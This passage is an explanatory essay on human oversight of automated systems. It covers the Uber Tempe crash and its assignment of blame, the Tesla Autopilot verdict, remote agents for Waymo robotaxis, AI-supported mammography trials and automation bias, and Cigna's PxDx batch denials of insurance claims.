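| 5.2 | 45 | Relabels her an unknown object, standing still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | 45 | Relabels her a bicycle, standing still | Looking down |
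| 2.5 | 45 | Expects the bicycle to travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object again, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle, directly in the car's path; braking held back for one second | Looks up at about 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 41 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | 39 | Vasquez's steering switches the software off | Turns the wheel |

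Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected Herzberg early, but the software failed to predict her path. It predicted an object's path partly from the object's earlier positions, and it discarded those positions whenever it changed the object's label. Although Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, the software treated her as a new object each time it relabelled her. When a label lasted long enough for a prediction, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Vasquez and other Uber drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing this way.

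Uber deliberately delayed braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If avoiding a crash would take harder or more sudden braking than Uber's limits allowed, the software waited one second so that it could check the hazard or the driver could take over. It didn't alert the driver when this second began. When the second ended, the software braked as hard as it was allowed to only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to make the impact less severe.

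Removing the one-second wait would probably not have saved Herzberg. Uber also limited how quickly braking force could build up, and a rough calculation suggests that even if the software had started braking immediately, within its limits, the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. The software lost much more time in the preceding 4.4 seconds, when it tracked her without recognising the danger.

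The Volvo also had its own collision warning and emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes couldn't prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Still, Uber had turned off a safeguard that didn't depend on anyone's attention, and after the crash its engineers found a way to run both systems together.

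Vasquez, the safety driver, had a clear view of Herzberg from at least 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. On that road surface, a driver who needed 1.5 seconds to react could have stopped in time if they noticed the danger about 2.6 seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

### How Uber had changed the job

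While the car was moving on public roads, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her own phone. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip, although Uber banned phone use at the wheel. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no interaction. Her lawyers later said that she was only listening to the show and was looking at work messages on her company phone.

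When Vasquez started training in 2017, each car carried two people. One watched the road while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. That autumn Uber gave both tasks to the driver, who now recorded events on a tablet. Uber said the tablet had made recording events simpler, and that using one person per car let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that the change came less than five months before the crash, and that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, used two people per car.

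The second person could also see what the driver was doing, which probably discouraged drivers from streaming shows. Uber had a camera facing the driver, but managers seldom looked at the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they found 18 drivers breaking the phone rule, and they retrained nine and dismissed nine. The Tempe centre alone employed 254 drivers at the time of the crash, and managers checked so rarely that the 18 cases are weak evidence of how common phone use was. Investigators found no sign that anyone at Uber had ever reviewed the recordings of Vasquez, who had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

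After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car. It installed a camera system that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds, and it limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two.

### Why watching fails

Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times in all. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, she looked away from the road for 26.5 seconds, her longest look away that night, and nothing happened. Looking away from a mostly reliable machine usually does no harm, and each time makes looking away again seem safer. The NTSB calls this automation complacency and found that Uber had done too little to counter it.

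Earlier in the trip, the driver had responded quickly to an alert. About 19 minutes before the crash, the software sounded an alert that it was about to hand back control, and she took the wheel three seconds later. In the crash, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, after she had looked up.

Safety drivers can also fail to act while looking at the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. After about 30 minutes, the car in front moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the automation did not avoid. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed even though they were looking at the object. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but neither this nor instructions about the system's limits prevented the crashes. These drivers saw the obstacle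 but didn't realise in time that they had to act, presumably because they expected the car to avoid it.

The drivers were volunteers on a closed track, and a trained safety driver might do better. But the result is a reason to take the "probably" in the NTSB's conclusion seriously, and it suggests that checking a driver's gaze with a camera solves only part of the problem.

This only partly explains Vasquez's conduct. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective watching applies to people who are trying to watch, and Vasquez had put her phone in the console before the drive started. Complacency helps explain why that seemed safe to her.

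### Who took the blame

Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. In March 2019 the prosecutor handling the case, Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk, decided there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Eight months later, the NTSB adopted its report on how Uber had run the tests. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to a lesser charge, endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

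The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Others were Arizona's lax supervision of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgement. Vasquez was the only one of these parties to face a criminal charge.

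The term "moral crumple zone" describes such outcomes. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, developed the idea from several well-known accidents involving complex automated systems and from press coverage of them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, according to a summary from EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and the technology's reputation is protected. Under Elish's definition, the operator has limited control and the blame is misplaced.

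Vasquez fits the first part only loosely. She had no say over the labelling software, the braking delay or the disabled Volvo system, but she could have taken over at any moment by touching the brake. She had a clear view, and she knew that the car was experimental and that her job was to watch it. Her case therefore differs from that of an operator overwhelmed by a fault nobody could have diagnosed in time, and it is hard to call holding her responsible a mistake.

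The prosecution treated the crash as one person's lapse, although Uber had made that lapse more likely and more deadly. The company could have kept a second operator in the car, checked the recordings of its drivers or left Volvo's automatic braking on. Any of these might have prevented Herzberg's death even with an inattentive driver. Criminal law partly explains the focus on the driver, since it is easier to prove that one person was negligent than to prove a crime that involves many managers' decisions. Still, the only person convicted was the driver, who had the least power to redesign the system.

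Ordinary people seem to divide blame in a similar way. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked participants about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. A main driver and a backup driver shared control of the car, and either could be a person or a machine. When only one of them made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether it was human or machine. When a human and a machine shared control and both made errors, participants blamed the machine less.

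Tempe was a case of the second kind. The experiments measured reactions to short written stories, so they don't show what a jury would decide after weeks of evidence. But Awad and colleagues worried that juries would be too lenient towards faulty automation and suggested that governments might need to set safety standards directly.

### A jury that blamed the manufacturer

In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, a feature that steers and controls speed but requires the driver to supervise. According to Ta Nea's *Kαμπάνα σε Tesla* (2026), he dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 100 km/h (62 mph) and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

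In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. It ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to ifeng's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The jury still put most of the fault on the driver, which fits the results of the blame experiments, though one verdict can't confirm them. The jury could divide responsibility by percentage because this was a civil case, which was not possible in Vasquez's prosecution.

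Another difference is that McGee was a customer. *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' argument that the jury heard enough evidence to find that he had been misled about Autopilot's safety. Vasquez had at least three weeks of training, and the NTSB ruled out lack of knowledge as a factor. Misunderstanding a system partly excuses a driver for not watching it, and shifts blame to the company if it encouraged the misunderstanding.

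The verdict may not stand. A federal judge refused to overturn it, as Ta Nea reported in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Kang (2026), in *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*, reports that business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce supported Tesla, arguing that such awards could hold back new products. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to cancel the award or, failing that, to reduce the punitive damages to three times the $43 million in compensation, or about $129 million.

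On 9 November 2026, Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict. *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports Tesla's argument that McGee's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash. If that argument succeeds, the law will treat the human driver as the sole cause, much as it did in Tempe.

### Remote staff for robotaxis

Driverless taxis have no safety driver to blame, but people still help them remotely. Waymo, the largest US operator, was running them in 15 US cities by August 2026, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about 70 Waymo agents are on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

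A Waymo car contacts an agent when it is unsure what to do, and the agent answers a question or gives advice. Waymo does not ask its agents to watch 43 cars each, which one person could not do. Its safety chief told a Senate hearing in February that the agents "do not remotely drive the vehicles", according to The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino ‘response agents’ for help*. Tesla's remote staff, by contrast, can drive a car at up to 10 mph.

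*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a critical report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, is based on answers from seven companies. None of them would say how often their cars need help from remote agents, so outsiders can't tell how busy the agents are or how much the cars depend on them. About half of Waymo's agents work overseas, where the average one-way transmission delay is 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 in the United States. Nobody could reliably prevent a crash like the one in Tempe over such a link, and most of the companies' staff have no brake to press anyway. The companies say the car remains responsible for driving safely and will ignore dangerous advice.

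A later incident casts doubt on that assurance. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent a remote agent a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt. The car was the first vehicle to stop, and five ordinary vehicles also passed the bus illegally.

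In this case, the human agent turned the car's correct decision into a wrong one. Markey's office asked whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or had received outdated information over a slow connection. The agent was in Michigan, so overseas staffing does not explain the error, and the bus was standing still, so a slow connection probably doesn't either. The narrow question put to the agent is a more likely weakness, because it let one mistaken word override the car's cautious decision. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. It is also investigating other incidents in Austin, and Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update in December 2025, a month before this incident.

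No federal standards govern remote assistance. For traffic offences, a 2017 Texas law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator, which suggests that the company would be responsible rather than the agent. If a remote agent's mistake injured someone, the victim would probably sue the company, since employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, though using outside contractors could complicate this. Whether a prosecutor would charge the agent personally, as happened to Vasquez, is untested. An agent who had only a short question and a video feed to go on would fit the description of a moral crumple zone much better than she did.

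## Radiologists and AI in breast cancer screening

In breast cancer screening, radiologists working with AI have found more cancers than those working without it. Radiologists are doctors who interpret medical images, in this case mammograms (X-rays of the breast), to look for cancers that the woman hasn't noticed. The radiologist is in the loop because the clinic waits for a radiologist's decision before calling a woman back for tests or telling her that all is well. Researchers can check these decisions afterwards against biopsies and cancer registries, so the share of errors caught is much better known here than for coding agents or test cars.

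### Ordinary double reading

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every scan. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in Germany. The two radiologists read independently, and if either sees something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist. If the suspicion remains, the clinic recalls the woman for further tests. At Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden, however, the second reader can see what the first one decided, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*.

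Reading screening scans is repetitive. A radiologist may read hundreds a week, and only about five or six women in every 1,000 have a cancer that screening can find. Even when two radiologists read each scan, they miss many cancers. German screening caught about 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The rest include interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal result and before the next screening. Some of these were visible on the scan, and others grew later.

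Double reading also gives an obviously normal scan as much of the second radiologist's time as the programme can spare for a doubtful one, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

### The Swedish trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested a different way of dividing that time. It randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to ordinary double reading or AI-supported reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

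In the AI group, software called Transpara first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Roughly the riskiest 1% of scans also carried an extra label, and radiologists were told to recall the women with these scans unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scans scoring 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas on the image, but hid these marks at first. The radiologist looked at the scan without the marks, then switched them on, and only then decided. Hernström and colleagues left the score visible because they wanted it to influence radiologists. They expected a low score to discourage unnecessary recalls and a high score to make radiologists search harder.

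The table combines their results with the final ones from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| | AI-supported reading | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Recalled women without cancer (false alarms) | 772 | 765 |
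| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers with almost the same number of false alarms and 44% fewer readings. Working hours may have fallen by a different amount, because a reading takes longer when there are marks to check and the AI group needed slightly more joint meetings about difficult cases (2,023 compared with 1,958).

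Interval cancers were the main test because they were diagnosed in women whom the programme had cleared. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more in these cancers, and it did. The AI group had 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases". The count was lower, but the difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance.

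Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, but adding the cancers found at screening to the interval cancers gives 420 with AI and 355 without. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer in the following two years, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have surfaced before the next screening. Some would have appeared later, and finding them early may save lives. Others might never have caused harm. Finding a cancer of this kind is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to treatment the woman didn't need. The 80.5% figure counts both kinds as successes.

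The types of cancer give some reassurance. Most of the extra cancers were invasive, meaning they had grown into surrounding tissue, but they were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The AI group also had more cancers of an aggressive type called triple-negative (16 compared with 6). Both groups had the same number of low-grade in situ cancers, which are confined to the milk ducts and are the most likely to be harmless. However, the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the slowest-growing grade (100 compared with 67). The next screening round should help show whether the extra cancers were early finds. If they were, the AI group should have fewer cancers in that round. MASAI did not measure deaths.

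### The German study

PRAIM, a larger study by Eisemann and colleagues, shows how radiologists used AI when they could choose when to use it. It covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German sites. Two radiologists still read each scan, and a scan counted in the AI group if at least one of them used the AI software.

The software tagged more than half of all scans as normal and had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. This was an alert that appeared only after a radiologist had judged one of these scans unsuspicious. It pointed to the area in question and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and rejected just over half. The ones they accepted led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

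After statistical adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, 17.6% more than the 5.7 in the comparison group. Recall rates were about the same in both groups.

The adjustment matters a lot because the radiologists chose, scan by scan, whether to use the AI, and they could already see the "normal" tags in their worklists. Some read the scans tagged normal in the AI software, then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because the AI software at first lacked a zoom feature they liked. As a result, the scans in the comparison group were more likely to show cancer, which made the AI look less useful than it was. Before adjustment, the two figures were closer, at 6.4 and 6.0.

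Eisemann and colleagues corrected for which radiologists read a scan and whether the AI had tagged it normal. They could not correct for unrecorded reasons for choosing a program, such as a radiologist first glancing at the image and seeing that it was difficult. As a check, they ran the same analysis on a comparison where the true effect should be zero and found an effect of 0.8%. This is encouraging, but the margin of error ran from about −10% to +12%, so the check could have missed a moderate bias. A randomised trial like MASAI avoids this source of bias.

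PRAIM also has no results on interval cancers yet, and overdiagnosis is a bigger worry than in MASAI. It found one extra cancer per 1,000 women with AI, but about 60% of the extra cancers were in situ, and the increase in invasive cancers was small enough to be chance. Staff from Vara, which sells the software, co-wrote the study. Still, MASAI and PRAIM used AI quite differently, in different countries, and both found more cancers. Recalls were about 8% higher with AI in MASAI and slightly lower in PRAIM, but either difference could be chance. Results were also good in a third programme, in Denmark, where cancers found rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings and false alarms fell by about a third after AI was introduced, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

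### When the AI is wrong

These averages don't show what happens on the scans the AI gets wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested this by giving 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to grade on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. A supposed AI suggested a grade for each scan. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

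| Radiologists | Correct grade when the AI was right | Correct grade when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Even they gave the wrong grade more than half the time when the AI's grade was wrong.

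The experiment demonstrates automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion, but it probably exaggerates its size. The radiologists never graded the scans without suggestions, so nobody knows how they would have done on those 12 without help. The AI was wrong 30% of the time, no patient's care depended on the answers, and a wrong grade doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a later experiment on brain scans that did include unaided readings. When the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 23% of the scans unremarkable, compared with 63% when they read without AI, while very experienced readers did not change their ratings. The experiment had only nine readers and 20 cases, so it is thin evidence that experience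 protects people completely.

An AI can also mislead readers by failing to mark a cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but its result is the more worrying one for screening because a missed cancer usually does more harm than an unnecessary recall.

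### Why the trials went well

A screening programme can detect more cancers with AI even if its radiologists do worse on the cases the AI gets wrong. Suppose the AI misses one cancer in ten and the readers' detection rate on those falls by 32 percentage points, as in the eye-tracking study. That lowers detection across all cancers by 3.2 points. The programme still detects more cancers overall if the AI raises detection of the other nine-tenths by more than about 3.6 points. MASAI's net gain was 6.7 points, which is compatible with the experiments. In the flight simulator, Skitka's students also did better overall with the aid but worse when it failed.

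MASAI also presented the AI's output differently. Dratsch's radiologists received the AI's grade, a complete answer they could adopt as their own. In MASAI and with PRAIM's safety net, radiologists looked at the image first, and the software then pointed to a place worth a second look, which takes seconds to check. Sánchez reports another experiment in which wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI. This suggests that it is important for radiologists to form a view before receiving anyone else's, and that a second radiologist who can see the first one's decision is also at risk of being misled by it.

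MASAI's readings weren't fully independent either, since the radiologists could see the score throughout. Still, they recalled only 38.9% of the women labelled extra high risk, despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms. Hernström and colleagues attribute the low number of false alarms to this willingness to overrule the software. Eleven of the 16 readers were also very experienced, reading more than 5,000 scans a year.

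The risk score was used to direct second readings to the scans where they could do the most good. Only 7.2% of scans scored 10, so nearly all the remaining women had one reader instead of two. The filter in the earlier checkpoint example works on the same principle, but in screening a person still looks at every scan that passes the filter.

Feedback may have helped too. When radiologists recall a woman, tests soon show whether she has cancer, but when they wrongly send her home, they may not find out for two years, if ever. The AI group had about 20% more cancers found in the analysis of the first 80,000 women, and 29% more in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to work with the AI and trusting it more as recalled women turned out to have cancer, though the change could also be due to chance.

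MASAI tested all these features together, so it can't show which of them mattered. Hernström and colleagues mention studies in Sweden and Hungary that added AI in other ways and found only 4% to 5% more cancers. They suggest that either the software or how it fitted into the work could explain the difference.

### Human–AI combinations in general

Combining people with AI gives good results less often than one might expect. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination usually beat people alone, but on average it did worse than the better of the two alone. The loss was small but clear, at 0.23 standard deviations.

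Combining people with AI tended to help when the people were better than the AI at the task, but adding a person tended to hurt when the AI was better. In one experiment on identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. A plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, while people who are worse at it overrule the AI when it is right. On average, combining the two also made performance worse on tasks that involved choosing between options. Combinations did better on tasks that involved creating something, although few of the experiments tested this.

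A medical trial that Sánchez describes shows the same pattern. Fifty doctors, half of them with access to the language model GPT-4, worked through written cases. Their median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that the result differs from mammography because the output is harder to check. A radiologist can look at a circled spot, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. He presents this as a hypothesis, since the trial didn't test why the doctors failed to benefit.

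The MASAI trial does not quite meet the standard that Vaccaro and her colleagues set, because it compared radiologists using AI with two radiologists working without it and had no group in which the AI decided alone. AI alone might have done worse, because it would have had to decide which women with high-scoring scans to recall. But the trial does not show whether the radiologists added anything on the low-risk scans.

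In nearly all the experiments pooled in the meta-analysis, a person received the AI's output and then made the final decision. The meta-analysis therefore provides little evidence about MASAI's main innovation, which was to use AI to set how much human attention each scan got.

### Losing the skill

Radiologists who rely on AI might get worse at reading mammograms without it. Sánchez found only one study that measured such deskilling directly, and it concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors working without AI found an adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

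The 19 doctors were experienced, and there were 1,443 procedures, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the doctors weren't randomly assigned to work with AI. Patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from those examined before it, the season had changed, and detection may already have been falling. The drop remained after adjustment for recorded differences, but adjustment can't account for unrecorded ones. Three months is also too short to show whether the drop lasts. It could reflect less effort rather than less skill, if the doctors had got used to having AI assistance.

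Even if the effect is real, patients are not necessarily worse off. In a randomised trial of similar technology, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. That is a bigger change than the decline in the Polish study, although the two studies aren't directly comparable. The patients at risk are those whose doctor has become used to AI but doesn't have it for their examination.

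MASAI can't show whether the same happens in mammography, because its radiologists kept practising unaided throughout the trial. They rolled a die before each session to decide whether to use AI. Bainbridge recommended similar regular hands-on work for plant operators, but radiologists would lose this practice in a hospital that uses AI for every scan. The arrangement also creates a small doubt about the trial's main result. If working with AI made the radiologists less careful in their unaided sessions, ordinary double reading would have looked worse than it is. There is no sign that this happened, but the trial would not have revealed it because the same people read for both groups.

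### Disagreeing with the AI in court

Radiologists also face a legal risk when they overrule the software. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 people to imagine themselves as jurors in the case of a radiologist sued for missing either a brain bleed or a lung cancer.

In the brain-bleed case, 56% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI, and 73% did when an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. For lung cancer, the figures were 65% and 79%. When the AI had also missed the problem, the share siding with the patient was not significantly lower than with no AI. Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms made them less likely to side with the patient.

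Real jurors hear witnesses and deliberate together, so these percentages don't predict verdicts. But rejecting an alert can still create legal risk. In PRAIM, radiologists rejected more than a thousand safety-net alerts. If one of the women concerned later develops cancer, the record may show that the software flagged the spot and the radiologist dismissed it. A radiologist worried about lawsuits would accept more alerts, and more healthy women would go through extra tests and anxiety. MASAI's low false alarm rate depended on radiologists overruling most of the extra-high-risk labels.

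To reduce automation bias, Dratsch has suggested making radiologists feel accountable for their own decisions. That could backfire if agreeing with the machine is the safest decision legally. Unlike the operators that the term "moral crumple zone" describes, radiologists have real control over the decision, but they may still be blamed for individual errors even if they use that control well on average. According to a September 2026 article cited by Sánchez, the body that handles negligence claims for England's health service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

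### Clearing scans without a radiologist

The current dispute is whether a radiologist needs to look at the low-risk scans at all. One precedent is an AI that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking the images. It caught 87% of cases in a trial of 900 people.

Eisemann and colleagues used PRAIM's data to simulate clearing every scan that the AI had tagged normal. This would have removed 56.7% of the reading. Screening with AI would still have found 16.7% more cancers than ordinary double reading, and recalls would have been 15% lower.

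In PRAIM's AI group, the software tagged 154,891 scans as normal. Radiologists still recalled 1,905 of the women, 20 of whom had cancer. Clearing these scans automatically would have spared 1,885 women a false alarm but left 20 cancers undiagnosed, at least for a time. There were about 94 false alarms for each cancer found among the scans tagged normal, compared with about five among the other scans.

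Radiologists using the AI software spent an average of 39 seconds on a scan tagged normal and 67 seconds on any other. If both readers took that long, they spent roughly 170 hours per cancer found among the scans tagged normal, and about two and a half hours per cancer found among the rest. Some health systems might still consider the 170 hours worthwhile, but those with too few radiologists would have to take that time from other patients.

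However, attentive readers might have found more than 20 cancers. Among scans that the AI had tagged normal, radiologists found 2.3 cancers per 10,000 in the comparison group, where neither radiologist filed their report through the AI software, and 1.3 per 10,000 in the AI group. The numbers are small and the groups weren't random, so the tag may not explain the difference. But we would expect such a difference if a "normal" tag makes people look less carefully, as the eye-tracking study suggests. A reader who trusts the tag adds little, so this effect would also weaken the case for keeping a radiologist on these scans under the present arrangement.

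Hernström and colleagues stress the importance of leaving the final decision to radiologists, but their evidence concerns recall decisions, where radiologists dismissed many of the AI's false alarms. It doesn't show that radiologists are needed to confirm low scores. A programme could keep radiologists for recall decisions without having them confirm low scores, but it would need another route for women who report a lump or other symptom. Such symptoms accounted for 15% of recalls in MASAI's AI group, and the software can't detect them.

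A stronger reason for caution is that an AI's performance can change from one clinic to another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that researchers ran Google's mammography AI on live cases at 12 British sites, without letting it affect care, and had to reset its thresholds because the scans differed from the earlier test data. A wrong threshold could make the AI miss many cancers before anyone noticed. Human review of each case doesn't guarantee that such a problem will be caught. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before an independent check of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Doctors could not tell this from seeing its alerts one patient at a time.

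Programmes could have radiologists read a random sample of the cleared scans, but cancers are so rare in these scans that the sample would give little warning. In PRAIM as a whole, radiologists found 45 cancers among about 262,000 scans tagged normal. A 5% sample would have contained about two of them. If the AI began missing twice as many, the sample would contain four or five, an increase that is hard to distinguish from chance. A sudden change in the share of scans tagged normal would show up faster, but it wouldn't reveal how many cancers the AI was missing. Interval cancers would reveal this, but only after about two years.

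## Health insurers' algorithms and the doctors who sign the denials

American health insurers can refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary, but many states require a company doctor, called a medical director, to review the claim first. This puts the doctor in the loop, but the doctor's signature on a refusal doesn't prove that anyone exercised judgement. A radiologist in breast screening has at least looked at the scan, while an insurer can arrange the work so that its doctors sign without seeing any information about the patient.

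### Cigna's PxDx system

In 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had persistent bone pain, and a blood test confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna, which managed his health plan, refused to pay for the $350 test, saying it was not "medically necessary". In 2023 ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, and The Capitol Forum examined internal Cigna records and found that the medical director who signed the denial letter had rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022.

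She could do this because of a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Cigna had drawn up a list of tests and treatments, with the illnesses for which it considered each one acceptable. Software compared claims with the list and sent mismatches to a medical director for denial. The software was closer to a lookup table than to modern AI. Former employees said that the directors signed the denials in batches without opening patient files. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

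Over two months, Cigna's doctors used the system to deny more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Even a rested, conscientious doctor would have caught no more errors without opening the files, so tiredness had little to do with the missed errors, unlike in approval fatigue among users of coding agents.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment by automatically approving routine claims with the right diagnosis codes. It also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. According to Cigna, the system denies nobody care because the reviews happen after treatment. However, the patient still gets the bill and may skip the test next time. Patients have sued, though their allegations remain unproven. *Cigna Patients Seek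 Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that on 30 October they asked a California federal court to let them represent 3 million people.

The financial reason for PxDx is clearer. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial cost a few hundred dollars to process, because a nurse screened the claim and a doctor reviewed it. For a cheap test, paying the claim cost less than reviewing it. PxDx reduced the cost of a review to almost nothing. As with other checkpoints, the insurer weighs the cost of review against the harm it prevents, which here is an unnecessary payment.

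In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It estimated that the change would lead it to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per refused claim. A full review of each claim would have eliminated the saving. Cigna acknowledged in its presentation that patients might pay more, but it added the test anyway.

Patients bear the cost of a wrongful refusal unless they appeal, and Cigna expected only 5% to do so. If an insurer wrongly refuses 1,000 claims of $350 each, and 50 patients appeal and win, it still keeps $332,500, minus the cost of handling the appeals. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who now helps doctors in disputes with insurers, said that denying everything and waiting for appeals makes sense "from a cost perspective".

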